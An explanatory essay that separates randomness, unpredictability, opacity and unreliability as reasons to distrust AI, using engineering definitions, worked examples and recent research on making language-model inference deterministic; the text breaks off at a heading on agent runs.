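# Randomness, Unpredictability, Opacity and Unreliability: Four Separate Reasons to Distrust AI

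## What the four properties are

Randomness, unpredictability, opacity and unreliability are four properties that critics of artificial intelligence (AI) cite as reasons not to trust an AI system with a task. A system is random if the same input can produce different outputs on different runs. It is unpredictable to people who cannot say in advance what it will do, and opaque to people who cannot explain why it behaves as it does. It is unreliable if it goes wrong too often. The distinctions matter in practice because engineers have a different remedy for each property.

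Everyday speech and much published writing blur these complaints together. Within two sentences, the University of Bath's *The limits of AI* (2025) contrasts "reliable AI" with newer language models, which it describes as less predictable in their behaviour, opaque in their workings and largely untested in their effects. *Trust and Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026), a University of Michigan working paper, asks readers to imagine a consumer product whose workings "no one really knows", and supposes that people would hardly trust it if it were a food or a drink.

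### An argument that runs them together

Mark Bailey (2023) argued for the connection explicitly in *Why humans can’t trust AI*. Bailey heads the department of cyber intelligence and data science at the National Intelligence University in the United States. He wrote the essay for The Conversation, a site where academics write for the general public, and Scientific American reprinted it in October 2023 as *How Can We Trust AI If We Don’t Know How It Works*.

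Bailey begins by writing that many AI systems have impenetrable inner workings, "making them fundamentally unexplainable and unpredictable". These are different properties. An output is explainable if someone can give reasons for it, usually after the event, and predictable if someone can say beforehand what it will be. Bailey offers no separate argument that the systems are unpredictable.

The same thing happens in Bailey's main example. A child runs in front of a self-driving car, and the software must either hit the child or swerve and perhaps injure the people inside. Bailey says a human driver could explain the choice afterwards, which would support trust, but nobody can get an explanation by looking at the trillions of numbers inside the car's software. He concludes that AI "fails the predictive requirement for trust". But the example concerns only what people can learn after the crash.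 A driver's explanation, however good, doesn't show that anyone could have predicted her choice.

Bailey then adds a point about norms. People expect others to act as they should, as well as how they usually do, and a car's software might treat hitting the child as the best available option. Researchers call this the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting a system to pursue what people want. Bailey counts it as "another source of uncertainty", but this changes the subject again, because a car that hits children does the wrong thing even if everyone can predict that it will.

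From this he concludes that AI lacks the qualities that would make it worthy of trust, and he applies that conclusion to electric grids and military systems. The essay contains no figure for how often any AI system fails, and an engineer would want that figure before connecting anything to a grid.

*Why humans can't trust humans* (2023), a parody posted in reply, replaces "AI" with "human" almost throughout and leaves most of the sentences otherwise intact. Nobody can look into a driver's brain either. Bailey's answer is that people can predict one another because they share the experience of being human. That is reasonable, but if shared experience lets one driver anticipate another, then the prediction doesn't depend on an explanation of how brains work.

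Danks (2017), in *Finding trust and understanding in autonomous technologies*, distinguishes trust based on prediction from trust based on explanation. He trusts his computer because he knows what it will do, including when it will break down, whether or not he knows why. He trusts his wife because he understands her beliefs and values, although she sometimes surprises him. He thinks self-driving cars make both kinds of trust difficult. Their usefulness comes from flexible responses that people may not expect, and people also misread the reasons behind those responses. When a ball rolls into the street, most drivers slow down in case a child follows it, but the car's software might register an obstacle and steer round it at full speed.

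Bailey has kept to his position. Air University Press's review of *Unknowable Minds*, his 2025 book on autonomous weapons, quotes him describing AI unpredictability as "grounded in the explainability and alignment problem".

### Four definitions

Randomness, which computer scientists also call nondeterminism, means that the same input to the same system can give different outputs on different runs. A music player on shuffle is random because pressing the same button on the same album may start a different song each time. The usual remedy is to fix the seed, the starting number of a pseudo-random generator, so that the generator produces the same sequence of numbers on every run.

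A system is unpredictable to a particular observer when that observer, with the knowledge and computing power they have, cannot say in advance what it will do. Someone who learned chess last week cannot guess a grandmaster's next move, but another grandmaster often can. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a paper by researchers in Valencia, Cambridge and elsewhere, illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving systems that all have the same average performance, 62.5%. One system's performance depends on how winding the road is and another's depends on the fog, so a passenger who knows the route and the weather can predict either quite well with a simple formula. Two others follow either a pattern that no simple formula captures or no pattern at all. A passenger who knew nothing about the road or the weather could use only the average to predict how any of the six would perform.

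Unpredictability also depends on what the observer is trying to foresee. A company that asks a language model for a marketing speech wants wording it could not have written itself, but it still needs to know beforehand that the speech will contain nothing offensive. Engineers address unpredictability with behavioural bounds, which are enforced limits on what a system can do whatever its outputs turn out to be, much as a speed limiter caps a lorry's speed whoever is driving.

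Opacity also depends on the observer, since a system is opaque to anyone who cannot explain why it produces the outputs it does. Most drivers cannot explain why an automatic gearbox changed down on one hill and stayed in gear on the next, but a transmission engineer could. The remedy for opacity is interpretability, which means explaining a model's outputs by what happens inside it, or building models simple enough to follow. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* separates opacity from unpredictability with the example of a delivery robot that fails to deliver a parcel. The paper focuses more on whether anyone could have anticipated the failure than on whether anyone can explain it afterwards.

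An alarm clock that fails to ring one morning in twenty is unreliable. In general, a system is unreliable when it violates its requirements too often over the inputs it receives in use. The standard remedy is redundancy, which means using several components for the same task, such as two alarm clocks, so that the system can still work if one fails.

The international standard for AI terms, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), has separate clauses on reliability, explainability and predictability, but none on randomness. Even so, the official definitions can still be confused. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?*, a working page that collects the committee's definitions, defines reliability as the "property of consistent intended behaviour and results". A reader could take "consistent" to mean either that the system repeats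 itself exactly or that it keeps getting things right. The same page defines predictability as a property that "enables reliable assumptions" about the output, so it uses one term to define the other.

### What a trained neural network is

Most of the systems in this dispute are neural networks, and a rough picture of one is enough to show where the four properties come from. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes them as layers of connected nodes. Each connection has a strength, a number called a weight. In a common design, a node multiplies each number it receives by the weight on that connection, adds the results, and passes on the total if it is positive or zero if it is not. If the inputs are 6 and 2 and the weights are 0.5 and −1, the node computes 3 − 2 and passes on 1. If the second weight is changed to −2, the sum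 is −1, so the node passes on 0.

A network repeats this small calculation an enormous number of times. It takes in an image as a list of numbers, one or more for each pixel, and outputs a label such as "pedestrian". Early layers may respond to edges and simple shapes, and deeper ones to faces or whole objects.

A training algorithm, not a programmer, sets the weights. It repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures the mistakes, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce those mistakes. Once training ends, the weights normally stay fixed until somebody trains the network again. Anyone who has the file can read every weight in it, but in a large network they cannot tell from those numbers why the network labelled one shape a pedestrian and another a shadow. Bailey describes this opacity accurately.

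A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, takes some text and produces a probability for each possible next piece, typically a word or part of a word. After "The capital of France is", it might give "Paris" 97% and spread the rest over thousands of alternatives. An extra step then picks one piece, adds it to the text and runs the network again. That step may draw at random according to the probabilities or always take the most likely piece. The discussion of seeding covers this choice.

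### Requirements, faults, errors and failures

Engineers who build aircraft controls and nuclear shutdown systems have long needed exact terms for what goes wrong, and the standard definitions are in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). The paper defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a wrong part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of an error, or what investigators judge to be the cause.

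A self-driving car might be required to stop for people in its path. A requirement is a condition the system must meet, and engineers try to state it as an effect on the world, without reference to the machinery. Suppose the training images included very few people pushing bicycles at night, and this left a fault in the network. The fault may lie dormant through months of daytime driving. Then one night a man pushes a bicycle across the road and the software records him as a stationary object, which is an error. If the car hits him, that is a failure. If a separate radar-operated brake stops the car first, the error has not led to a failure to stop for him, and engineers would call the design fault-tolerant.

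The vocabulary fits neural networks a little awkwardly, because a fault in a network may be spread over millions of weights, none of which is wrong on its own. A fault in ordinary software is often a line of code that someone can find and correct.

Avižienis and colleagues also recognize that a system can meet its specification and still fail if the specification doesn't properly describe the system's purpose. Bailey's worry about norms falls into this category. If a car's software treats hitting a child as optimal, somebody set the wrong objective or left out a requirement, and the result is an ordinary engineering failure.

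The failure rate is how often a system fails, which engineers count per hour, per mile or per demand (each occasion on which the system has to act). Avižienis and colleagues define a dependable system as one that avoids failures more frequent or more severe "than is acceptable", and the acceptable rate varies enormously with the use. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, report that aviation rules allow for no catastrophic failure in the whole operating life of an aircraft type. That works out at about one per billion hours of flight. By contrast, many people would keep the alarm clock described above, which fails one morning in twenty.

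For systems that can kill people, a developer usually has to defend such a figure in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that opacity weakens this case. Testing alone, they say, cannot support the very low failure rates that critical systems need, so engineers must also understand how a design works, and the insides of a machine-learning system do not allow that understanding. Their conclusion resembles Bailey's, but their argument is different and much harder to dismiss. On their account, opacity removes part of the evidence that would justify confidence in a low failure rate. It does not make the system fail more often, and they do not need to call the system unpredictable.

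### Trust as justified reliance

"Trust" here means justified reliance. In *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023) quote the philosopher Sanford Goldberg, who defines relying on something to do a job as acting on the supposition that it will do it. People rely on seat belts this way. Reliance is justified when there is good evidence for the supposition, regardless of whether the user feels confident or uneasy.

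Some philosophers reserve the word "trust" for relations between people. On Annette Baier's influential account, trusting someone means counting on their goodwill, which a seat belt does not have. Thomas Metzinger, who served on the European Commission's expert group on AI ethics, called trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense". Readers who agree with them can replace "trust" with "justified reliance" throughout without changing any of the arguments about the four properties.

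Reliance is justified only for particular purposes and under particular conditions. A hospital might be justified in letting a program sort X-rays by urgency while a radiologist is on duty, but not in letting it read them alone overnight.

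## Why none of the four implies another

Showing that a system is opaque does not show that it is unreliable. There are twelve possible inferences of this kind from one of the four properties to another, and all twelve fail. A few small examples will show this once the properties are defined exactly.

### The four properties in one notation

Think of a system as a function f that turns three things into an output y:

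y = f(i, r, s)

Here i is the input, such as a photograph or a typed question, and r is any random draws the system makes during the run. The surroundings, s, are everything else that can affect the output, including the temperature of the chips, the clock time, data that earlier runs left in memory, and other programs on the same machine. A requirement defines which outputs are acceptable for each input.

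A system is random if f can give different outputs for the same i when r or s changes. A language model that samples each word at random fits this definition, unlike a pocket calculator.

A system's failure probability, p, is the chance that the output breaks the requirement:

p = Pr[f(i, r, s) breaks the requirement]

The chance p depends on how often each combination of input, draws and surroundings occurs in use, so the same system can have a different p in each place people use it. The system is unreliable for a particular use if p is higher than is acceptable for that use.

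Neither randomness nor the error rate p depends on who is watching. An inspection camera that misses one cracked bottle in 500 has the same error rate whether an engineer or a child is watching it.

Unpredictability depends on the observer, and *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* has a formula for it. Unpredictability for a given observer is the lowest average penalty achieved by any forecasting method that observer can use, given limits on computing power, memory, time and data. The penalty is based on comparing forecasts with what happens. One common penalty, the Brier score, is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 90% forecast therefore gets a penalty of 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. The paper uses the formula for how well a system will perform, but it works equally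 well for what the system will do.

Opacity also depends on the observer, although nobody has an equally neat formula for it. A system is opaque to a person who has no explanation for why f gives this output y for this input i.

### Deterministic software that nobody can predict

In their short note *Deterministic v Stochastic Behaviour of Software*, the computer scientists Ladkin, Thimbleby and Thomas (2024) reply to an argument that they say comes up every so often: software is deterministic, so its behaviour isn't a matter of chance, so statistics can't describe its failures. They think the argument wrongly treats "deterministic" and "predictable" as synonyms.

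*Randomness, Unpredictability, Opacity and Unreliability* begins by explaining determinism. For any given state of the computer's memory, the instruction "add 1 to n" leads to exactly one next state, in which n is larger by 1 and nothing else has changed. A program made only of such instructions always ends in the same state if it starts from the same memory and receives the same inputs.

Real machines meet this standard less often than people suppose. The hardware must have no intermittent faults, and the system must not keep data from earlier runs or read a clock. The software must be free of race conditions, in which the result depends on which of two processes finishes first. Race conditions in the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, killed patients. Hardware faults, stored data, clock readings and race conditions all belong to s.

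A program that does meet the standard can still be unpredictable. Ladkin and colleagues give the example of pseudo-random number generators, which people write to be unpredictable. A programmer can repeat a test by fixing the seed, but predicting the next number without the seed can take more computing power than anyone has.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that predictability depends on the observer. Without the seed, no one with realistic computing power can tell the output of a strong pseudorandom generator from true randomness. The existence of such generators is a conjecture, though most of cryptography rests on it. Someone who has the seed can predict every number the same program will produce.

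Ladkin and colleagues imagine a robot hand that throws a die in a closed room while people watch through a window and bet on the result. The laws of motion determine which face lands up. A gambler who films the release and sends the video to a fast enough computer will know the result, while everyone else has a one-in-six chance of guessing it.

### The logistic map

An even simpler case needs no secret and only one line of arithmetic. The logistic map is the rule

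x → 4x(1 − x)

A sequence can start from any number between 0 and 1, with each new value found by multiplying the current value by one minus itself and then by 4. Starting from 0.3, the next value is 4 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.84, and the one after that is 4 × 0.84 × 0.16 = 0.5376. The biologist Robert May made rules of this type famous in the 1970s as models of animal populations, and Ladkin and colleagues use a similar rule in their note.

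Now start again from 0.3000001, which differs from 0.3 only in the seventh decimal place.

| Step | Starting from 0.3 | Starting from 0.3000001 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3000000 | 0.3000001 | 0.0000001 |
| 10 | 0.04342 | 0.04338 | 0.00005 |
| 15 | 0.177 | 0.174 | 0.003 |
| 20 | 0.942 | 0.877 | 0.065 |
| 23 | 0.863 | 0.075 | 0.789 |

The gap roughly doubles at each step, on average, until it is about as wide as the interval. An observer who knows the starting number to only six decimal places therefore cannot predict where the sequence will be after about 25 steps. Better measurement helps very little, because each extra decimal place extends the prediction by only three or four steps.

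Computers have the same difficulty because they round numbers. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about sixteen digits, so after fifty-odd steps the machine's results are unrelated to those exact arithmetic would give. But the same program running on the same machine produces the same wrong numbers every time.

The sequence is neither random nor opaque. Anyone with a calculator can follow every step and explain why each value came out as it did. The values also always stay between 0 and 1, because the product x(1 − x) is never negative and never more than a quarter. Anyone can guarantee this without forecasting any of the values.

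From almost any starting point, the sequence spends about a fifth of its steps below 0.1 and another fifth above 0.9. Finzi and colleagues make the general point that observers who cannot predict a chaotic system exactly can still learn how its states are distributed. Suppose a machine behaved like this map and failed whenever its value rose above 0.9. An engineer could estimate its failure probability at about 20% without knowing which step would fail next.

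### Where a deterministic program gets its failure probability

If a program fails on some input, it will fail on that input every time until somebody fixes the fault. *Software Reliability and Dependability* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2000) explains that software reliability still involves probability because nobody knows which inputs will arrive, or which of the untried ones will trigger a fault. This uncertainty about inputs remains even if the program never varies.

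Ladkin's *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* (2015) uses an urn of coloured balls to show how a deterministic program can have a failure probability. Each time the program runs, a ball labelled with the input goes into the urn, white if the output matched the specification and black if it didn't. Frequent inputs therefore get more balls. Someone then draws a ball without looking, notes its colour, puts it back and stirs. The chance of drawing black is the proportion of black balls, which is the program's failure probability over its recorded use. Because the program is deterministic, balls with the same label always have the same colour, and the only randomness is in which ball is drawn.

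A program that calculates people's ages might crash for anybody born on 29 February. Four years contain 1,461 days, so if births are spread evenly, the program fails for one person in 1,461 among the general public, or about 0.07%. If a club for people with leap-day birthdays installs it, it fails for every member. The code is the same in both cases, and a programmer who has read it can say exactly who will crash it.

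Some engineers reject this use of statistics. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, describe a program that adds 1 to a stored counter at each run and fails when the counter passes 65,535. The first 65,535 successful runs would give anyone great confidence, but the next run fails. They conclude that the urn is the wrong model because the chance of success isn't the same each time. Industrial standards also differ. The aviation standard DO-178C gives no method for assigning failure rates to software, while IEC 61508, the standard for industrial safety equipment, allows statistical evaluation.

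Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, answers that the urn was meant only for trials that start from the same state and are independent of earlier trials, which engineers arrange by resetting the memory. He seems right about the logic. The stored counter is part of s, so Daniels and Tudor have shown that an engineer who ignores s will get p badly wrong, but not that p doesn't exist. Their practical warning is still good because, as Ladkin admits, software can depend on things its designers have overlooked. He repeats a story about a ship's radar that stopped working when testers jammed GPS signals. The manufacturer had said that the radar didn't use GPS, but one small component did.

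Jensen (2015) raises a harder objection in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, an exchange on a mailing list for safety engineers. Jensen, who had spent decades on military systems, wrote that the events that make software fail in combat are irregular, competitive and dependent on one another, and that ordinary probability describes them poorly. Inputs chosen by an enemy may have no stable frequencies, in which case p has no definite value. Engineers then need another measure, such as the worst outcome an enemy could cause. But this difficulty comes from the inputs, so it is no reason to call the software random.

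### One property at a time

A system that has one of the four properties but lacks the other three shows that this property doesn't imply any of the others. The logistic map, for example, is unpredictable, but it is neither random nor opaque, and it is reliable if the requirement is that its values stay between 0 and 1.

The Miller–Rabin test, which computers use to check whether a large number is prime, shows that a random process can be reliable, well understood and predictable. Each round picks a number at random and uses it in a calculation on the candidate. A prime always passes, while a composite number, one that is the product of smaller numbers, passes for at most a quarter of the possible picks. One round is therefore a poor test, but rounds take little computation, and the chance that a composite passes twenty rounds with fresh picks is at most one in 4²⁰, which is less than one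 in a trillion. Mathematicians understand exactly why this bound holds, and somebody who already knows the factors can predict the result with near certainty. Replacing the random picks with a fixed list would weaken the guarantee, because for any such list there are composite numbers that pass every time.

A stopped clock is unreliable, but it isn't random, unpredictable or opaque. It shows ten past four all day, anyone can predict what it will show tomorrow, and the flat battery explains why. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) separates predictability from reliability because failure can be predictable. Under the formula in *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, a system that always gives the worst possible result has zero unpredictability, because a forecaster who predicts that result every time incurs no penalty. The paper therefore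 recommends looking for systems that are both predictable and good.

Opacity, the property that matters most in disputes about AI, does not imply any of the other three. Forsberg, Lindén and colleagues point out in *Challenges in Using Neural Networks in Safety-Critical Applications*, a paper about aircraft, that a neural network is deterministic once it has stopped learning, so the same image always gets the same label. Suppose a warehouse has run such a network on photographs of all 1,000 parts in its catalogue and found every label correct. A clerk who runs the same photographs again can predict each label from the first set of results, and every label will be correct, but she still won't know how the network tells a bolt from a rivet.

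| System | Random | Unpredictable | Opaque | Unreliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miller–Rabin test, twenty rounds, to someone who knows the factors | Yes | No | No | No |
| Logistic map after 25 steps, required to stay between 0 and 1 | No | Yes | No | No |
| Frozen network, rerun on images with known labels | No | No | Yes | No |
| Stopped clock | No | No | No | Yes |

The warehouse is an artificially easy case. Forsberg and colleagues stress that engineers cannot try every input in advance, and give the example of a 512 by 512 pixel colour picture. The number of possible pictures of that size has nearly 1.9 million digits. The clerk's list doesn't cover new pictures, so for those she can have only a statistical description of what the network does. That makes the network harder to predict. It may also be unreliable, but someone has to test it to find out. Neither conclusion follows from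 her inability to explain the network.

Aspirin is a more realistic case of opacity without unreliability. Doctors prescribed it for some seventy years before John Vane and his colleagues worked out, in 1971, how it relieves pain. The discovery made aspirin much less opaque but did not change how often it worked.

A system can have three of these properties without the fourth. Suppose a chess program uses a large neural network and chooses at random between moves it rates as almost equal. It is random, its human opponents can't predict its moves, and nobody can fully explain them. But if the requirement is to beat human players, it is also extremely reliable.

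### The links that do exist

Two of the properties can still affect the others. Randomness limits what anyone can forecast, and *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* works out the limit for a biased coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The best possible forecaster says "70%" before every toss and still receives an average Brier penalty of 0.21, however much computing power she has. For one narrow question, the link is a matter of logic, because an observer cannot be certain of the exact output of a single run if it depends on random draws she has no way of knowing.

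A random process can still be predictable. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, a forecaster can say that 10,000 tosses will produce between 6,900 and 7,100 heads, and she will be right about 97% of the time. If the coin is simulated and she has the seed, she can predict every toss. The random draws may also make no difference to anything she cares about, as when a satnav picks at random between two equally quick roads.

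In *Perceived System Predictability* (2026), Schuff, Adel and Vu measured the effect of randomness on ordinary users. They showed 200 people twenty restaurant reviews that a program had labelled as positive or negative, then asked them to predict its labels for new sentences. For some of them, random noise disturbed the scores the program gave to words. These people made significantly fewer correct predictions, but they didn't seem to notice, since they rated the program as no less predictable than the others did.

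*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) lists unpredictability for users among the effects opacity can have, which is a common view. If so, explanations should improve people's predictions. In the experiment above, Schuff and colleagues also gave some participants a heatmap or a bar chart showing how much each word had contributed to the label. Heatmaps made the program feel more predictable than bar charts did, but neither had a significant effect on how many labels people predicted correctly. This was one small task with a simple program, and a better explanation might well help with a different one. Still, the result suggests that anyone who relies on a link between opacity and unpredictability should check that it holds in their case.

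Opacity has a more serious connection with reliability. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2000 that many software systems had grown so complex that no single person understood them. They wrote that this leaves people uncertain about a program's properties, "particularly its reliability and safety". Bloomfield and Rushby make the same complaint about machine learning, that opacity doesn't change p but makes it harder to find out.

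Someone could object that these links make it unnecessary to separate the four properties. The AI systems that worry people are opaque, and opacity makes them harder to predict and their failure rates harder to establish. On this view, we could simply call opaque systems untrustworthy and leave the distinctions to philosophers.

One of these properties can cause another, or make it harder to detect, without implying it, because an implication holds in every case. Opacity, for example, can make it harder to judge whether a system is reliable, but it doesn't by itself make the system unreliable, and there are other ways to test reliability. Doctors in 1950 could not explain how aspirin worked, but they could count the patients whose headaches went away. A critic who concludes that a system will fail too often because nobody can explain it hasn't looked for that kind of evidence.

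Sometimes no other evidence is available. Bloomfield and Rushby's point about testing applies to any use that can tolerate almost no failures, and a critic can reasonably refuse to rely on an opaque system for such uses. But she is claiming that nobody knows p, and a developer can answer her with any sound evidence about p, even if it doesn't explain the system. To claim that p is too high, she needs evidence of failures.

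## Randomness and what seeding fixes

Of the four properties, randomness has the simplest remedy, which is to fix the seed. This often isn't enough for an AI system, because its outputs can also vary for reasons unrelated to random numbers.

### One step of text generation

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step the network gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run, give the formula as:

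p_i = exp(z_i / T) / [exp(z_1 / T) + exp(z_2 / T) + … + exp(z_K / T)]

Here z_i is the score of token i, K is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which the developer or user sets. The exponential function, exp, makes every number positive, and dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a delivery firm's chatbot has written "Your parcel will arrive on", and only three tokens have a real chance of coming next. "Monday" has a score of 2, "Tuesday" 1 and "Friday" 0. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. The probability of "Monday" is therefore 7.39 ÷ 11.11, or 0.665. A temperature of 0.5 doubles every score before the exponential is taken, which favours the highest-scoring token and raises the probability of "Monday" to 0.867.

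| Next token | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Range at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 | Range at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2 | 0.665 | 0 to 0.665 | 0.867 | 0 to 0.867 |
| Tuesday | 1 | 0.245 | 0.665 to 0.910 | 0.117 | 0.867 to 0.984 |
| Friday | 0 | 0.090 | 0.910 to 1 | 0.016 | 0.984 to 1 |

The program lays the probabilities end to end between 0 and 1, so that each token has a range, and then draws a pseudo-random number. It outputs the token whose range contains that number. A draw of 0.70 gives "Tuesday" at a temperature of 1 and "Monday" at 0.5.

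If the programmer fixes the seed, the generator produces the same draws on every run, including 0.70 at this step. At a temperature of 1, the customer then reads "Tuesday" every time she asks. With another seed, the draw might be 0.31 and she would read "Monday" every time, though the seed doesn't affect when the parcel will come.

In the notation used earlier, y = f(i, r, s), the seed fixes only r. If the customer adds "please" to her question, the scores shift slightly, and so do the ranges. If the range for "Monday" now ends at 0.71, the same draw of 0.70 gives "Monday".

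Developers who want the same answer every time often set the temperature to zero. The sampling formula divides by the temperature, which can't be done with zero, so programs treat this setting as an instruction to take the token with the highest score. This is called greedy decoding. It involves no random draw, so a seed has no effect, and the same question should get the same answer, though in practice it often doesn't.

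### Why answers vary at temperature zero

The explanation starts with rounding. Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits, and they round after each addition. A computer that keeps three digits would add 4 to 1,000, get 1,004 and round it to 1,000. Adding another 4 would give 1,000 again. If it added the two 4s first, it would get 8, and 1,000 + 8 would round to 1,010. The total therefore depends on the order of the additions. Many language models store their numbers in a format called bf16, which keeps between two and three significant digits.

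In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Horace He rejects many engineers' explanation for the changing order. They blamed graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run these models. A GPU does thousands of calculations at once, and if it added up the results as they arrived, the order would depend on which finished first. He points out that a program on a GPU can multiply the same two large tables of numbers 1,000 times and get exactly the same result each time.

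The order depends instead on how many requests the GPU is processing together. A server collects requests from different users into a batch, because a GPU can process many of them almost as quickly as one. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a sum of four numbers, a + b + c + d. If only one request is waiting, the GPU splits the sum between two of its processors. One adds a + b, the other adds c + d, and the GPU combines the results. If four requests are waiting, every processor is already busy, so each computes whole sums from left to right. Rounding can make the results of the two methods differ.

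The server as a whole is therefore deterministic, since the same set of requests always produces the same answers. But a user who sends one question can't control who else is asking. Other people's requests are part of the surroundings, s, and a seed doesn't affect them.

Thinking Machines Lab sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, at temperature zero, to Qwen3-235B, a large open model. It got 80 different responses, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens, ending with "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Of these, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both are true, because Queens is part of New York City.

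Rounding errors are tiny, so they can change which token the model picks only when two tokens have almost equal scores. But once one token differs, the model generates the rest from different text. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 350 requests one at a time and then repeated them on a busy server. The two outputs for each request usually agreed for hundreds of tokens, and some pairs agreed for all 512. But after the first difference, most pairs hardly matched again.

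*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examines requests sent one at a time, so that batching could not vary, and finds that reusing stored calculations can also change the output. A server often keeps its calculations for the opening of a prompt and reuses them when another prompt begins the same way. This changes how many tokens the server processes in one pass, which changes the order of the additions.

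An image generator given the same prompt and seed can still produce a different picture if the computing setup changes. *Reproducible by Seed?* (Conde, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models that produce pictures from written prompts, with the prompt and seed fixed. Repeating a run under identical conditions reproduced every pixel. Generating the pictures in batches changed nearly all of them, and switching to another type of GPU had an effect of similar size. For Emu3.5, none of 100 batched pictures matched the version made alone. Most of the changed pictures were as good as the originals, but some that contained digits or counters were visibly worse.

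How much this matters depends on the task. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 1,319 school maths problems to a smaller Qwen model at three levels of server load. The load changed the wording of 790 solutions but the final answer to only 33 problems. This affected which problems the model got wrong, but it still got about 94% right at every load, as it did in a deterministic mode that gave identical text whatever the load.

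Other tasks seem more sensitive. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of hosted models in which the best and worst scores obtainable from repeated runs differed by up to 70%.

### The price of identical answers

The direct fix is batch invariance, which means one request's output doesn't depend on the other requests the server processes with it. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on a GPU, so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 texts about Feynman were then identical.

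The new batch-invariant kernels are slower because no single order of addition suits both a batch of one and a batch of 200. In a test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with ordinary software and 55 seconds with the new kernels, or 42 after the lab improved one of the kernels.

Later the same month LMSYS, the group that develops the popular server program SGLang, added a deterministic mode to it based on these kernels. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports an average slowdown of about 34% and recommends the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. LMSYS measured the slowdown without reusing stored prompt calculations, a common way to save time.

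SGLang's mode also covers sampling at temperatures above zero. Ordinary sampling software can give a request different random draws when the other requests in its batch change, even if the seed is the same, so LMSYS let users attach a seed to each request. The program uses that seed to compute a noise value for every token, adds the noise to the token scores, and picks the token with the highest total. If the noise follows the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, each token is chosen with exactly its softmax probability.

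In 2026 several groups found faster methods. Gond and colleagues, at Microsoft Research and the University of Washington, built a system called LLM-42 that relies on differences between runs being rare. It generates text at full speed, then recalculates a block of tokens in a batch of fixed size and keeps the tokens that match. At the first mismatch it uses the recalculated token, discards the rest of the block and continues from there. More than half of the requests in their tests needed no correction, and users who don't need repeatable text skip the check. In one test, on a server handling eleven requests of which one had to be repeatable, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens a second, compared with 415 in SGLang's deterministic mode and 931 with no determinism.

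Zhao and colleagues keep the fast kernels but always run them at the same batch size. Their system, CoRun, processes each prompt on its own and then generates text in batches of 256, filling empty places with dummy entries. It ties the random draws to the request, so they stay the same wherever the request sits in the batch. Throughput was 15% to 324% higher than with batch-invariant kernels. On a quiet server, however, the dummy entries waste most of the chip's capacity, and with a single request CoRun was slower than batch-invariant kernels at batch sizes above 64.

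In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) sought a stronger guarantee. They tested the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM, another widely used server program. With a small Google model, Gemma 3, every mode still produced mismatched scores when they varied the batches, the splitting of prompts or the reuse of stored work. They then built their own server program, also called Vosti, with a computer-checked proof that none of these things can change a request's scores, provided the compiler and the chip behave as they should. All 5,488 of their test comparisons matched to the last bit. The proof is Vosti's main advantage, since the program generates tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's deterministic modes but is slower overall than SGLang's.

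Xin and colleagues came closest to ordinary speed. They found that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that much of the variation comes from the server switching between kernels as the batch size changes. Their method, Detent, fixes the choice of kernels before the server starts. With it, each token took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as usual, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times in the built-in deterministic modes. If the kind of traffic later changes, the chosen settings may no longer suit it. In the worst case Xin and colleagues tested, each token took about four times as long as with the right settings.

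These groups used different models, chips and workloads, so their headline figures are not a reliable way to rank the methods. For instance, when Xin and colleagues ran LLM-42 on their own machine, it was slower than Detent on live chat traffic even when only 2% of requests had to be repeatable. Still, as of the end of 2026, performance overhead is no longer a strong argument against deterministic text generation.

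The guarantees are also narrow. CoRun's does not cover changes of chip, kernel version or number format, and the others have similar limits. If a provider replaces its GPUs, the answers may change even if the model stays the same.

### Where the runs of an agent diverge

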